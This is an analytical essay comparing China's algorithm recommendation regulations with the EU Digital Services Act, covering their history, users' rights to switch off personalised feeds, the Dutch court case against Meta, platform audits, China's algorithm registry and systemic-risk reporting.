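# China's Algorithm Recommendation Rules in Western Analysis and in Comparison with the EU's Digital Services Act

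## The two laws and the analysts who compared them

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions ("the Provisions") are a Chinese regulation on the software that decides what people see online. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. They were the first national regulation written specifically for recommendation algorithms to take effect. The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, later that year. The DSA covers many subjects besides recommendation algorithms, but the two laws overlap enough that Western analysts have repeatedly compared them.

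A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a user sees, such as videos in a feed, products on a shop's page or search results. A short-video app, for example, logs which clips a person watches and for how long, which accounts they follow and which links they open. It combines that record with facts about the clips, such as how new and how popular they are, to rank them, and shows the ones at the top. The person's next actions feed into the next ranking. According to The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), this feedback loop often makes a particular result hard to reproduce or explain. Many platforms also store user tags, which are labels for a person's presumed interests, and use them to choose recommendations. EU data-protection law has a broader term, profiling, for the automated use of personal data to assess or predict someone's interests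 or behaviour.

Much of the Western analysis comes from a few institutions. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, has published translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy since 2017. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published the fullest history of how Chinese officials came to write the Provisions. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin describes itself in *Getting China right* as Europe's largest research institute on contemporary China. Its *Governance* page lists a private foundation, Stiftung Mercator, as its sole owner and main funder. The page also lists the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, among the sponsors of MERICS's 2024 projects, and states that no funder may influence the institute's findings.

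### From a news app to a regulation

The Provisions grew out of a dispute over the news app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), launched in 2012 by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. The app used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app only matched people with what interested them, should not try to teach them values, and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's flagship newspaper, replied the same month that the age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever.

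In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan reconstructed what followed by tracking the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" through Chinese state media. Criticism peaked in September 2017, when the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. The articles blamed the algorithms for spreading vulgar content, shutting readers inside an "information cocoon" and harming creators, and called on the government to improve its rules. In December the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the app replaced its social news channel with one that promoted the Party's account of events. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app for sharing jokes and memes. Zhang apologised publicly.

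Sheehan accepts that the official complaints had some basis. Deceptive medical advertising was a real problem on Chinese platforms, and a student had died in 2016 after treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. An employee of another algorithm-driven app told Sheehan that whenever monthly user numbers dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds. But in his account, the main motive was control of the news agenda. Since 1949 the Party had largely decided which stories were prominent, and it could always hold some person responsible for the choice. Toutiao had handed that choice to an algorithm. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, therefore calls information control a central goal of the Provisions and of the next two Chinese AI regulations.

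In the years between, regulators relied on stopgaps. In 2019 the CAC had an industry alliance set up a technical committee, which drafted a pledge for companies to protect user data and respect users' right to choose. A regulation of December 2019 required platforms to promote politically desirable content in their lists of hot topics, but did not clarify what the right to choose meant. A year later the Party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms in a long list of subjects for new legislation by 2025, and on 27 August 2021 the CAC published a draft of the Provisions for comment.

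By then the text also covered concerns unrelated to news. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, the two companies that dominate food delivery in China, set such tight deadlines that couriers ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The article went viral. People who advised on the Provisions told Sheehan that it was the reason the text protects workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Sheehan mistakenly lists that clause among the additions made between the draft and the final version. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) already includes it as Article 17. The final version only added the names of some of the rights at stake, including pay, rest and holidays.

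### What changed between the draft and the final text

*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) translates the final version and records five changes from the draft. The most visible is to enforcement, which the draft left to the CAC and its local offices. The final version adds the industry ministry, the police ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation (China's antitrust authority), while the CAC keeps overall coordination.

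One new article requires any provider of online news to have a state permit and forbids it from generating fake news. Another requires providers to attend to the needs of older users, including protection from fraud. A third bars providers from using algorithms to unreasonably restrict competitors or act as monopolists. DigiChina and Sheehan attribute this competition rule to the arrival of the antitrust authority. The draft had already forbidden "self-preferencing" and "improper competition" in its article on manipulated rankings, but the final version gives competition its own article and drops the word "self-preferencing."

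The fifth change removed a ban on discriminatory user tags from Article 10. The draft said that providers "may not set up discriminatory or biased user tags". The final article still forbids tags built on unlawful or harmful information but no longer mentions discrimination or bias, and DigiChina's list gives no reason for the removal. Some readers missed the change, including Bundtzen (2022), whose analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, quotes the deleted phrase as part of the law in force. The closest surviving rule, on pricing, forbids providers from using a consumer's habits or preferences to impose unreasonably different terms of sale.

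DigiChina's list is not exhaustive. Article 12, for instance, originally required providers to make their ranking rules more transparent and understandable, but now only encourages them to do so.

The additions also shifted the numbering, which causes confusion because much of the best-known commentary dates from August and September 2021 and cites the draft. The Diplomat, for example, cites Article 20 for the duty to file information with the state, but in the law in force that article is about couriers. Articles 1 to 12 kept their numbers. Of the later articles, the ones analysts cite most often moved as follows.

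| Subject | Article in the draft | Article in force |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users how the algorithm works | 14 | 16 |
| Switching off recommendations; user tags | 15 | 17 |
| Minors | 16 | 18 |
| Older users | none | 19 |
| Workers under dispatch algorithms | 17 | 20 |
| Price discrimination | 18 | 21 |
| Filing with the CAC | 20 | 24 |

### Who and what each law covers

Article 2 of the Provisions names five types of algorithm:

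- those that generate or synthesise content;
- those that personalise recommendations;
- those that rank and select items;
- those that filter search results;
- those that dispatch work and make decisions, such as the assignment of orders to drivers.

Any provider that uses one of these algorithms to supply information to users over the internet in mainland China falls under the rules, whatever its size. In deciding how closely to supervise a provider, the authorities consider both its size and its service's ability to sway public opinion or mobilise people. That ability, rather than the number of users, determines who must file with the algorithm registry, the CAC's record of such systems.

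Vincent Brussee, then an analyst at MERICS, explained in China Observers' *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China's Online Ecosystem* that, because of this geographical limit, the Chinese rules cover Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app for China, but not its TikTok app, even though the two share most of their source code. In Europe, TikTok is subject to the DSA.

The DSA defines a recommender system more narrowly, as a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information in its interface, including in search results. It has no equivalent of the Chinese clause on dispatching couriers. Its basic rules, which include a duty to explain how recommendations work, apply to online platforms with users in the EU. SCL's *Digital Services Act starts applying to all online platforms in the EU* (2024) notes an exception for firms with fewer than 50 employees and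 an annual turnover below €10 million. Stricter rules apply to services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. Their duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, the DSA's term for broad harms to such things as health, minors, fundamental rights and civic debate.

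The European timetable was much slower than the Chinese one, which gave companies two months between publication and enforcement. The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022, but most of it has applied only since 17 February 2024. The largest services had less time. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces Article 92, under which their duties began four months after the Commission notified them of their designation. The Commission made its first designations on 25 April 2023, naming 17 platforms and two search engines, according to Reed Smith's *D(SA)-Day for VLOPs and VLOSEs*. The Provisions had therefore been in force for nearly a year and a half before the strictest European duties applied to any company.

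Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the Commission added Reddit, the game platform Roblox and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the DSA's list of very large platforms and search engines on 31 August 2026, bringing the total to 28. The three services have until January 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* classes ChatGPT as a search engine. The Chinese rules covered content-generating algorithms from the start, although Beijing soon wrote separate regulations for them.

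### How analysts first read the draft

In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Paul Triolo, a senior fellow at the Paulson Institute, placed the draft within the campaign against large technology platforms that Chinese regulators had pursued for the past year. He argued that Alibaba and Tencent had spread, largely unregulated, into many parts of the economy, and that their predatory practices had provoked a backlash. Xi Jinping had meanwhile begun to signal that technology companies could not work for profit alone. On this view, the rules on addiction, pricing and users' choices are all part of one effort to control platforms, partly for the benefit of consumers.

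Triolo's reading explains the timing and breadth of the draft well, but its origin less well, since the Party's dispute with Toutiao came several years before the campaign. Sheehan's history is consistent with a rule that was first about who controls the news agenda, and to which officials added economic grievances as the campaign intensified.

Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, who worked on both translations, observed that China's algorithm rules apply to companies offering internet services, from social media to ride-hailing, but not to the government's own use of algorithms. He saw the same pattern in China's 2021 data-protection law, which strengthens people's rights as consumers and employees but avoids strong, enforceable rights against the state.

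In an interview that Kevin Schoenmakers published as *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (2021), Creemers tied this to a wider difference between legal traditions. European law, he argued, starts from principles, such as a resident's right to privacy against individuals, companies and governments. Chinese rules start from an outcome that officials want, and therefore tend to micromanage. That would explain why the Chinese text covers pop-up windows, fake likes and couriers' holidays in 35 short articles. Creemers thought the Chinese method was faster, because regulators can leave a business alone while it serves 100 million people and write new rules when it serves a billion.

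The contrast describes the two legal systems better than the two laws. Like the Chinese rules, the DSA regulates companies, not governments. Europeans' protection from their own authorities comes mostly from other law, including the constitutional rights that Creemers had in mind. The DSA is also not a pure statement of principle. In *EU Policy Choices in the Digital Services Act*, Gerda Falkner (2026) tested the popular picture of a "rights-driven" EU facing a "state-driven" China by comparing the debates before the DSA's adoption with the final act. She concluded that the EU "hardly performs according to the ideal-type's expectation". Creemers told Schoenmakers that the EU's aims in consumer protection were "not far removed" from China's, since both face the same problem, which has a limited number of possible solutions.

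Analysts have drawn three competing conclusions about the Provisions. *China's regulations on algorithms* (2023), a briefing from the German political foundation FES, presents them as a model of regulation in the public interest, with lessons for Europe on protecting platform users and workers. Bundtzen sees them as an instrument of political control presented in the language of user protection. Brussee sees them as a precedent because a state has decided which values algorithms should promote, and he argues that Europe needs to answer the same question democratically.

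## Explaining and switching off recommendations

The case for reading the Provisions as consumer protection rests mostly on their third chapter, on users' rights. Article 16 requires providers to explain their recommendations, and Article 17 requires them to let users switch them off. Articles 20 and 21 protect couriers and shoppers. The closest European rules are Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA, which deal only with recommendations.

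Under Article 16 of China's rules, a provider must clearly notify users about its recommendation service and publish the service's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms "in a suitable manner". Article 27 of the DSA is more specific about the form. Platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems, and any options for changing them, in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must provide this information to "recipients of the service". Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out in *The EU Digital Services Act* that this term includes advertisers and other business users.

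Article 17 of the Chinese rules requires a provider to offer either an option that does not target the user's individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Article 38 of the DSA requires at least one option without profiling for each recommender system. But Article 38 binds only the very large services, whereas Article 27's duty to explain recommendations covers online platforms generally, as a contribution to Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. A European video app with ten million users must therefore explain its feed but need not offer a version without profiling, while a Chinese app of any size must offer one of the two options in Article 17.

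Article 27(3) could be read as filling that gap, since it calls for an easily accessible control that lets users change their preferred option at any time. However, Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) found in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* that platforms mostly appeared to read it as a duty to make existing options accessible, not to create new ones.

Article 17 also contains two rights that Articles 27 and 38 lack. Users must be able to choose or delete the user tags used to make their recommendations. Where an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must give an explanation and bear any legal liability.

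### A user in Shanghai and a user in Paris

Douyin gave users in China finer control over their recommendations than TikTok gave users in Europe. When Reviglio and Fabbri looked at Douyin in November 2024, users could edit the interests that the app had inferred about them. It grouped these under headings such as travel and "food delicacies", and divided the latter into narrower interests, including traditional snacks and buying ingredients. Users could also set how much each interest should count, which is more than Article 17 requires. TikTok users in Europe could block particular words and hashtags, add a feed of science and technology videos, or reset their personalisation.

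When a user switches personalisation off, Douyin must stop targeting the user's characteristics or stop recommending altogether, depending on which design it has chosen. TikTok must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Reviglio and Fabbri confirm that it offered one, though they call the usefulness of a wholly non-personalised feed "quite debatable". Neither law prescribes what should replace the personalised feed. Both apps can presumably still rank videos by popularity or novelty, and Douyin must still promote approved values.

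If Douyin ignores her choice, she can use the complaint channel that Article 22 requires it to run, or go to the regulators under Article 30, who can issue a warning and order a correction. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The draft had capped fines at 30,000 yuan (about $4,600). Creemers told Schoenmakers that this was "pocket change" for Alibaba, though he thought the CAC might get around the cap by counting each infraction separately. The Paris user's position depends partly on how courts interpret the DSA, which a Dutch case has begun to test.

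### Shoppers and couriers

Creemers told Schoenmakers that the Chinese rules would give much more power to individual consumers and to traders who sell through platforms. He saw the EU's aims in consumer protection as "not far removed" from China's.

Article 21 addresses a practice whose Chinese name Creemers translates as "using big data to kill the mature". A platform estimates how much each customer is willing to pay, then charges regular customers more than newcomers for the same product. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, Triolo added that owners of expensive phones and people whose purchases suggested a large budget also paid more. Article 21 forbids "unreasonably" different terms but does not define "unreasonable".

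Article 20, the worker clause, has the best-documented history. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces it from the *Renwu* investigation of Meituan and Ele.me to the final text. The investigation drew more than 3 million views on the social network Weibo within a month, and state media reprinted it and joined in the criticism. Meituan responded by giving couriers eight minutes of "flexible time". Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, which many people saw as passing the problem on to them. In July 2021 the CAC and six other government bodies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set and judge deliveries, and to use a "moderate" one with looser time limits. A month later the CAC released its draft of the Provisions, which included the worker clause.

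Sheehan and Du doubt that officials commissioned the article, but they think its timing helped, because the campaign against technology companies had made such criticism welcome. The authorities were willing to act on the couriers' behalf but not to let them bargain for themselves, and the police detained couriers who tried to organise strikes.

There is some evidence that the pressure changed the algorithms. In its filing with the CAC, Meituan stated that it shows customers the longest of four estimated delivery times. Ele.me stated that it does not use the minimum time, and described ways for couriers to ask for more time. These are the companies' own accounts, but an employee of one of them told Sheehan and Du that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. It is hard to judge how much of this was due to Article 20, because the July document dealt with delivery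 times directly, while Article 20 only requires platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest and to improve the relevant algorithms.

Steven Rolf, who wrote the FES briefing, expected the Provisions to help platform workers by making algorithmic management more transparent and by bringing "social stakeholders" into the design of algorithms. But Article 20, the worker clause, does not require consultation with couriers or unions. Breaches of it also do not attract the fines that apply to breaches of the off-switch requirement, because Article 32 leaves the worker and pricing clauses to be enforced under other laws. Although Rolf refers to the public interest, he argues that the rules are part of an effort to win social acceptance for these technologies and make them more effective while China races to the technological frontier.

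On 8 October 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security proposed much more specific protection in 54 draft articles covering couriers, ride-hailing drivers and livestreamers. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* (2026), platforms would have to explain the basic principles and mechanisms of their algorithms to workers. The draft would also prohibit algorithmic discrimination and require a human to review any decision to ban a worker's account or stop sending them jobs. Wang Tianyu, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Yicai Global that opaque algorithms had long been among these workers' main complaints. The ministry still saw a need for such rules more than four years after the Provisions took effect, which suggests that Rolf was too optimistic about transparency as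 well.

### Tags, explanations and hidden switches

Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that users would gain much control. In a DigiChina commentary on the draft rules, she noted that explicit tags are only a small part of how Douyin chooses videos. Which videos a person watches, and for how long, matters at least as much, and she could not see how the app would display that concisely. TikTok already let users download their data, but only as a spreadsheet with thousands of rows.

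Douyin's tag panel is a partial answer. It presents inferred interests in a form that an ordinary person can use. But if Toner is right about the rest of the system, a user who deletes the "travel" tag may keep seeing beach videos because she watches them to the end.

Toner also expected the right to an explanation to be hard to enforce, because the techniques for explaining algorithms were immature. The Chinese technologist Xiong Jie explained the difficulty in an article for the news site Guancha, published the day after the Provisions took effect and translated by CSIS as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. In a linear regression, the simplest kind of prediction model, each fact about the user, such as age or a past purchase, has a weight, so anyone with access to the model can see which facts produced a recommendation. A deep-learning system passes the same facts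 through many layers of calculation whose intermediate values often correspond to almost nothing in the real world, so even its engineers may not know why it works.

European platforms have the same problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

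Toner thought that switching off personalisation was probably the only real option a Douyin user would have. Xiong tried it on the shopping site Taobao and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Both offered the switch, but it took him some time to find, even though he works in IT and was looking for it. After he turned personalisation off on Zhihu, the app's "Select" page showed at most three new items a day. Old answers kept returning, sometimes twice on the same page, and nothing appeared from the site's list of most popular questions. Xiong suspected that Zhihu was deliberately limiting the feed to push people back to the personalised version.

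This was one person's test of two apps in the first days of the new rules, so it cannot show how Chinese platforms behave today, but it does expose a weakness in the text. Creemers had read the draft to mean that a company could not deny its service to someone who switched the algorithm off. Article 17 contains no such guarantee, and it sets no standard for the quality of the service that remains. Xiong suggested reversing the default, so that apps would need a user's express permission before personalising anything, which neither the Provisions nor the DSA requires.

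### The Dutch case against Meta

Meta's European users had similar complaints about Facebook and Instagram. EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* describes a feed without profiling that was hidden behind a logo, where few would look for it. People who chose it lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages, and the app switched back to Meta's own feed the next time they opened it.

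The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, using a fast-track procedure because the Netherlands was to hold parliamentary elections on 29 October. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38 of the DSA. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Users have to act deliberately to choose a feed not based on profiling, and the court did not accept that they deliberately reverse that choice by moving to another part of the app. It also reasoned that making people choose again at every visit leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

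The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when they change sections or close the app. Meta also had to make the option directly accessible in several places, including the short-video section of both services. It would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. By comparison, the maximum fine in the Provisions is 100,000 yuan. Meta objected that the work would take at least six to twelve months, and the appeal court suspended the orders until the end of 2025. Meta introduced the changes for about 96% of users on 6 January 2026, three months after the first ruling.

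On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and raised the cap to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). The appeal did little to settle whether Meta broke the DSA, because Meta had by then withdrawn its objections to that finding and the judges dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. According to the judgment, Meta still disagrees with the finding and intends to contest it in full proceedings. The reading of Articles 27 and 38 therefore rests on a single provisional ruling at first instance. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not ruled when Fabbri wrote in late July.

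The orders apply only in the Netherlands, so they don't directly help the TikTok user in Paris. Fabbri thinks the case could still shape how the rest of the EU reads the law, especially as the Commission has not issued its own interpretation of Article 27(3).

The courts also did not decide how much worse a platform may make the version without profiling, a question raised by Xiong's experience with Zhihu. Bits of Freedom complained that users who opted out lost essential functions. But it had not based a legal claim on that complaint, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disregarded it.

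### What the auditors checked

The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, which should catch controls that do not work. Solarova and colleagues examined how auditors carried out these checks, using the four public reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. Two researchers read each report in full. The team then recorded what the auditors said they had done on each platform to check three sets of rules, one of which was Articles 27(3) and 38.

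The auditors tested different things. On YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings and concluded that the settings had an influence, but did not say how large it was. On Facebook and Instagram, it checked that a control was available and "directly and easily accessible", in two reports with nearly identical wording. KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's controls had worked throughout the audit period. TikTok received a negative conclusion where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed despite comparable difficulties.

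The Dutch ruling makes EY's finding on Meta look weak. Fifteen months after the audit period ended, a judge found that the option was not directly and easily accessible in several parts of the same two services. Meta may have changed its interface in the meantime, and the auditors were not applying the court's test. But an auditor who checks only that a button exists will not notice that the app does not keep the user's choice. Solarova and colleagues add that such checks also cannot show whether the alternative feed has stopped profiling people or merely uses less of their data.

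As a remedy, they propose running simulated users on the live platform for days or weeks and recording whether switching the option on changes what those users see. They concede that such tests are technically demanding, often hard to replicate, and so far poor at imitating how real people behave. Their study is also limited because they could not see the audits' confidential annexes, which contain the detailed procedures.

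Toner thought few people would want to switch off recommendations because they are so central to enjoying an app like Douyin. If she was right, even a switch that works may matter little. The Commission does not seem to know how many people use one. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling, according to Fabbri. If a platform hides the switch or resets it at every visit, low use would not show how many people would have preferred a feed without profiling.

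### Lessons for Europe

The fullest legal comparison of the two sets of user rights is by Reviglio and Santoni, in *Governing Platform Recommender Systems in Europe* (2023). They compare how the Chinese and European rules treat the accountability of algorithms and the self-determination of users, and draw five lessons for Europe:

- Policy needs sounder research on social media, possibly including experiments run on the platforms themselves.
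- Profiling inevitably reduces people to a few traits, and regulators should tackle the aim behind it, which is to maximise engagement.
- All users are vulnerable to manipulation by algorithms and design, so the law should define it better and do more to detect and prevent it.
- Rules for recommender systems cannot be separated from rules on interface design, content moderation and the visibility of posts.
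- Users could help to hold platforms to account, and gain more control over their own feeds, by taking part in governance.

Most of these describe problems that China has not solved either, and none is a proposal to copy a Chinese clause. The fourth has proved especially sound, since the dispute with Meta was almost entirely about where a menu was and whether the app remembered a setting.

In Reviglio's later article with Fabbri, the two suggest that tags like those Chinese users already have on Douyin would be an easier way to match recommendations to what users want. They also propose letting people set the percentage of their feed that is personalised, so that they need not choose between full personalisation and none. They expect platforms to resist giving up influence over what users choose, and do not think real user control will arrive soon.

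## What platforms must show and answer for to regulators

A setting that turns off personalized recommendations protects only the people who use it, so both laws also require platforms to report to the authorities, who can demand changes for every user. China mainly uses a registry of individual algorithms, while the EU relies on yearly assessments of the risks that each very large platform creates.

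### What companies file in China

Article 24 of the Provisions applies to providers whose algorithms have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which the text does not define. These providers must file with the algorithm registry within ten working days of starting a service and report any change to the filed information within ten working days of the change. If the materials are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to accept the filing and publish it under a number, which the provider must display in its app or on its website.

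Article 24 only outlines what a filing contains. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) gives more detail, drawn from the registry's user manual, which included screenshots of parts of the online form. Companies had to name every data set they had used to train the algorithm, give its source, and state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. They also had to upload an "Algorithm Security Self-Assessment". The manual did not explain what "security" covered, but Sheehan and Du thought it could include control over public expression, misuse of the system or attacks on it.

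Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared the official documents and public entries of the Chinese registry with those of a British one. They found that the CAC supplies a separate self-assessment template for each type of algorithm. The template for recommendation and ranking systems emphasises bias, manipulation and users' autonomy. Companies also report their monthly active users, personalisation controls and measures to protect young people. They must name a person responsible for the algorithm and prove that the person works there. This again gives officials someone to hold responsible, which the Party had complained it lost when Toutiao replaced an editor with an algorithm.

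The public sees very little of this. The CAC released its first 30 filings in August 2022, mostly as single pages with six short answers. According to the entry for Weibo's "hot search" list, the algorithm adds together a topic's search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du observe that someone who knew nothing about Weibo's algorithm could have guessed as much. The food-delivery companies' filings were more informative, perhaps because the public outcry gave them more reason to explain themselves.

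Sheehan and Du found that filing apparently did not give the government direct access to algorithms or their code, although some observers had assumed it did. Officials can still ask for more during inspections, when Article 28 obliges providers to supply technical and data support, but they may struggle to use what they get. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their systems to the CAC at a meeting.

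By November 2025 the registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, according to Pi and colleagues. About three quarters of the organisations had filed only one algorithm, while Tencent had filed 33 and ByteDance 23. Nearly 88% of the entries concerned generative AI, a category Beijing added later, so the older types together accounted for somewhat more than 700. Pi and colleagues argue that even entries with little detail are useful in large numbers, since they show which companies are building what. But the CAC publishes them as batches of Word documents, so anyone who wants to search them must first compile them by hand.

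The British register has nearly the opposite design to China's. It covers the algorithms of public bodies rather than companies and publishes much fuller records in a searchable database, but nobody verifies them, and organisations face no penalty for failing to file. In 2022 it published a record from the police on a tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse, with a list of 46 risk factors and a promise of an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the police had neither added the assessment nor noted in the record that they had put the tool on hold. A fuller public record would therefore not be enough to fix the Chinese system.

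### Registration or licence?

If the CAC can refuse a filing because it dislikes how an algorithm behaves, the registry is in effect a licensing system. The pseudonymous Bit Wise describes two opposing views in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, cites lawyers who observed that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security, which made registration work more like licensing.

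Zhang and Sheehan were both writing about generative AI, and their disagreement shrinks when recommendation algorithms are considered separately. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process and found two parallel procedures. The original algorithm filing was relatively easy and "largely a formality". Public-facing generative models also faced a second procedure, in which officials tested them before release and could ask for repeated changes. The lawyers contradicted one another on some details, but many sources agreed on this basic difference. Sheehan's description therefore fits chatbots, while an ordinary video feed seems to need only registration.

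The wording of the Provisions supports this. A company files after it has started the service, and under Article 25 the CAC must accept any filing whose materials are complete. Pi and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole Chinese system as "pre-market approval" and state that deployment without a filing number is illegal, which is hard to reconcile with a filing deadline that falls after launch.

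Their better evidence comes from practice rather than the text of the rules. Some app stores have removed apps that had not complied and now require a filing number for new ones, so a company that depends on those stores may need the number before it can launch. Some local governments also reward filing. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine in the Provisions. None of this shows that officials reject recommendation algorithms because of how they work. Pi and colleagues, who studied the registry's formal design, concede that they could not easily observe how regulators check companies' submissions or whether regulators have the capacity to check them.

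### Risk reports, audits and data in the EU

The DSA has no equivalent registry. Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess the systemic risks of its whole service at least once a year, including how its recommender systems influence them. Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An independent auditor checks the platform's compliance under Article 37, though Solarova and colleagues found that some of these checks were shallow. Platforms must publish their risk and audit reports but may remove confidential information.

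Under Article 40 of the DSA, the Commission can require a platform to hand over data and to explain how its recommender system is designed, how it works and how the company tested it. Vetted researchers can apply for internal data to study systemic risks, and the article also covers access to data that is already public. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* notes that the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 over researchers' access to data. Preliminary findings are the Commission's provisional view that a platform has broken the law, and the platform can reply before any decision.

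In both systems, the company writes the first assessment of itself. Chinese self-assessments go only to the authorities, whereas anyone can read the public version of a European risk report and criticize its reasoning. Isola (2026) did this with TikTok's report for 2025 in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

TikTok acknowledged in that report that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" could harm people's well-being even when every video followed its rules. Its main remedy was "dispersion", which avoids recommending similar videos on such themes in a row. TikTok rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium afterwards. But the same rating also covered extended use and people comparing themselves with others, so Isola could not tell how TikTok had judged the effect of the recommendations themselves. TikTok also based the lower rating partly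 on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed, which is not evidence that dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that break no rules.

Regulators can also use the reports as evidence against the company. In a December 2026 case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the European Commission pointed out that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). To the Commission, this suggested that Meta had failed to learn from experience.

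China and the EU also differ in who decides what counts as harm. Sheehan and Du note that China does not invite citizens to evaluate bias in the algorithms. The government defines security and risk, and Sheehan and Du see the registry as reinforcing the Party's role as the final judge of both. The DSA lists broad categories of risk, the platform applies them to its own service, and the Commission can overrule the platform, subject to court review. The Commission still has wide discretion, because a category such as mental well-being can cover a great deal, but it must give reasons that the platform can contest.

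### A feed of weight-loss videos

Suppose a 15-year-old girl watches a few weight-loss videos to the end, and her feed then fills with similar ones. No single video is illegal.

If the girl uses Douyin in China, two articles apply. Article 18 forbids providers from pushing information to minors that may affect their physical or mental health or lead them towards "harmful tendencies", and from using recommendations to lead them into online addiction. Article 8 forbids algorithmic models that lead users of any age to addiction or excessive consumption, and requires providers to check their models and the results regularly. In Toner and colleagues' translation, Article 18 covers information that "may" harm a minor, so a regulator would not have to prove that the videos had hurt the girl.

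The company, however, would have trouble knowing when it had broken the rule, because the articles do not limit similar videos or viewing time. In her comments for DigiChina on the draft, Toner asked how a ban on addicting users could fit an app whose algorithm is designed to keep people watching. The final text did not resolve this. Article 12 does encourage "scattering interventions", which appear to be much the same technique as TikTok's dispersion, but it lets the provider decide whether to use them.

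If she uses TikTok in France, the DSA applies, but none of its articles specifically bans the feed. The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess the risk properly or to reduce it. The Commission opened proceedings on 19 February 2024, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* (2026), and has since issued two sets of preliminary findings that bear on her case.

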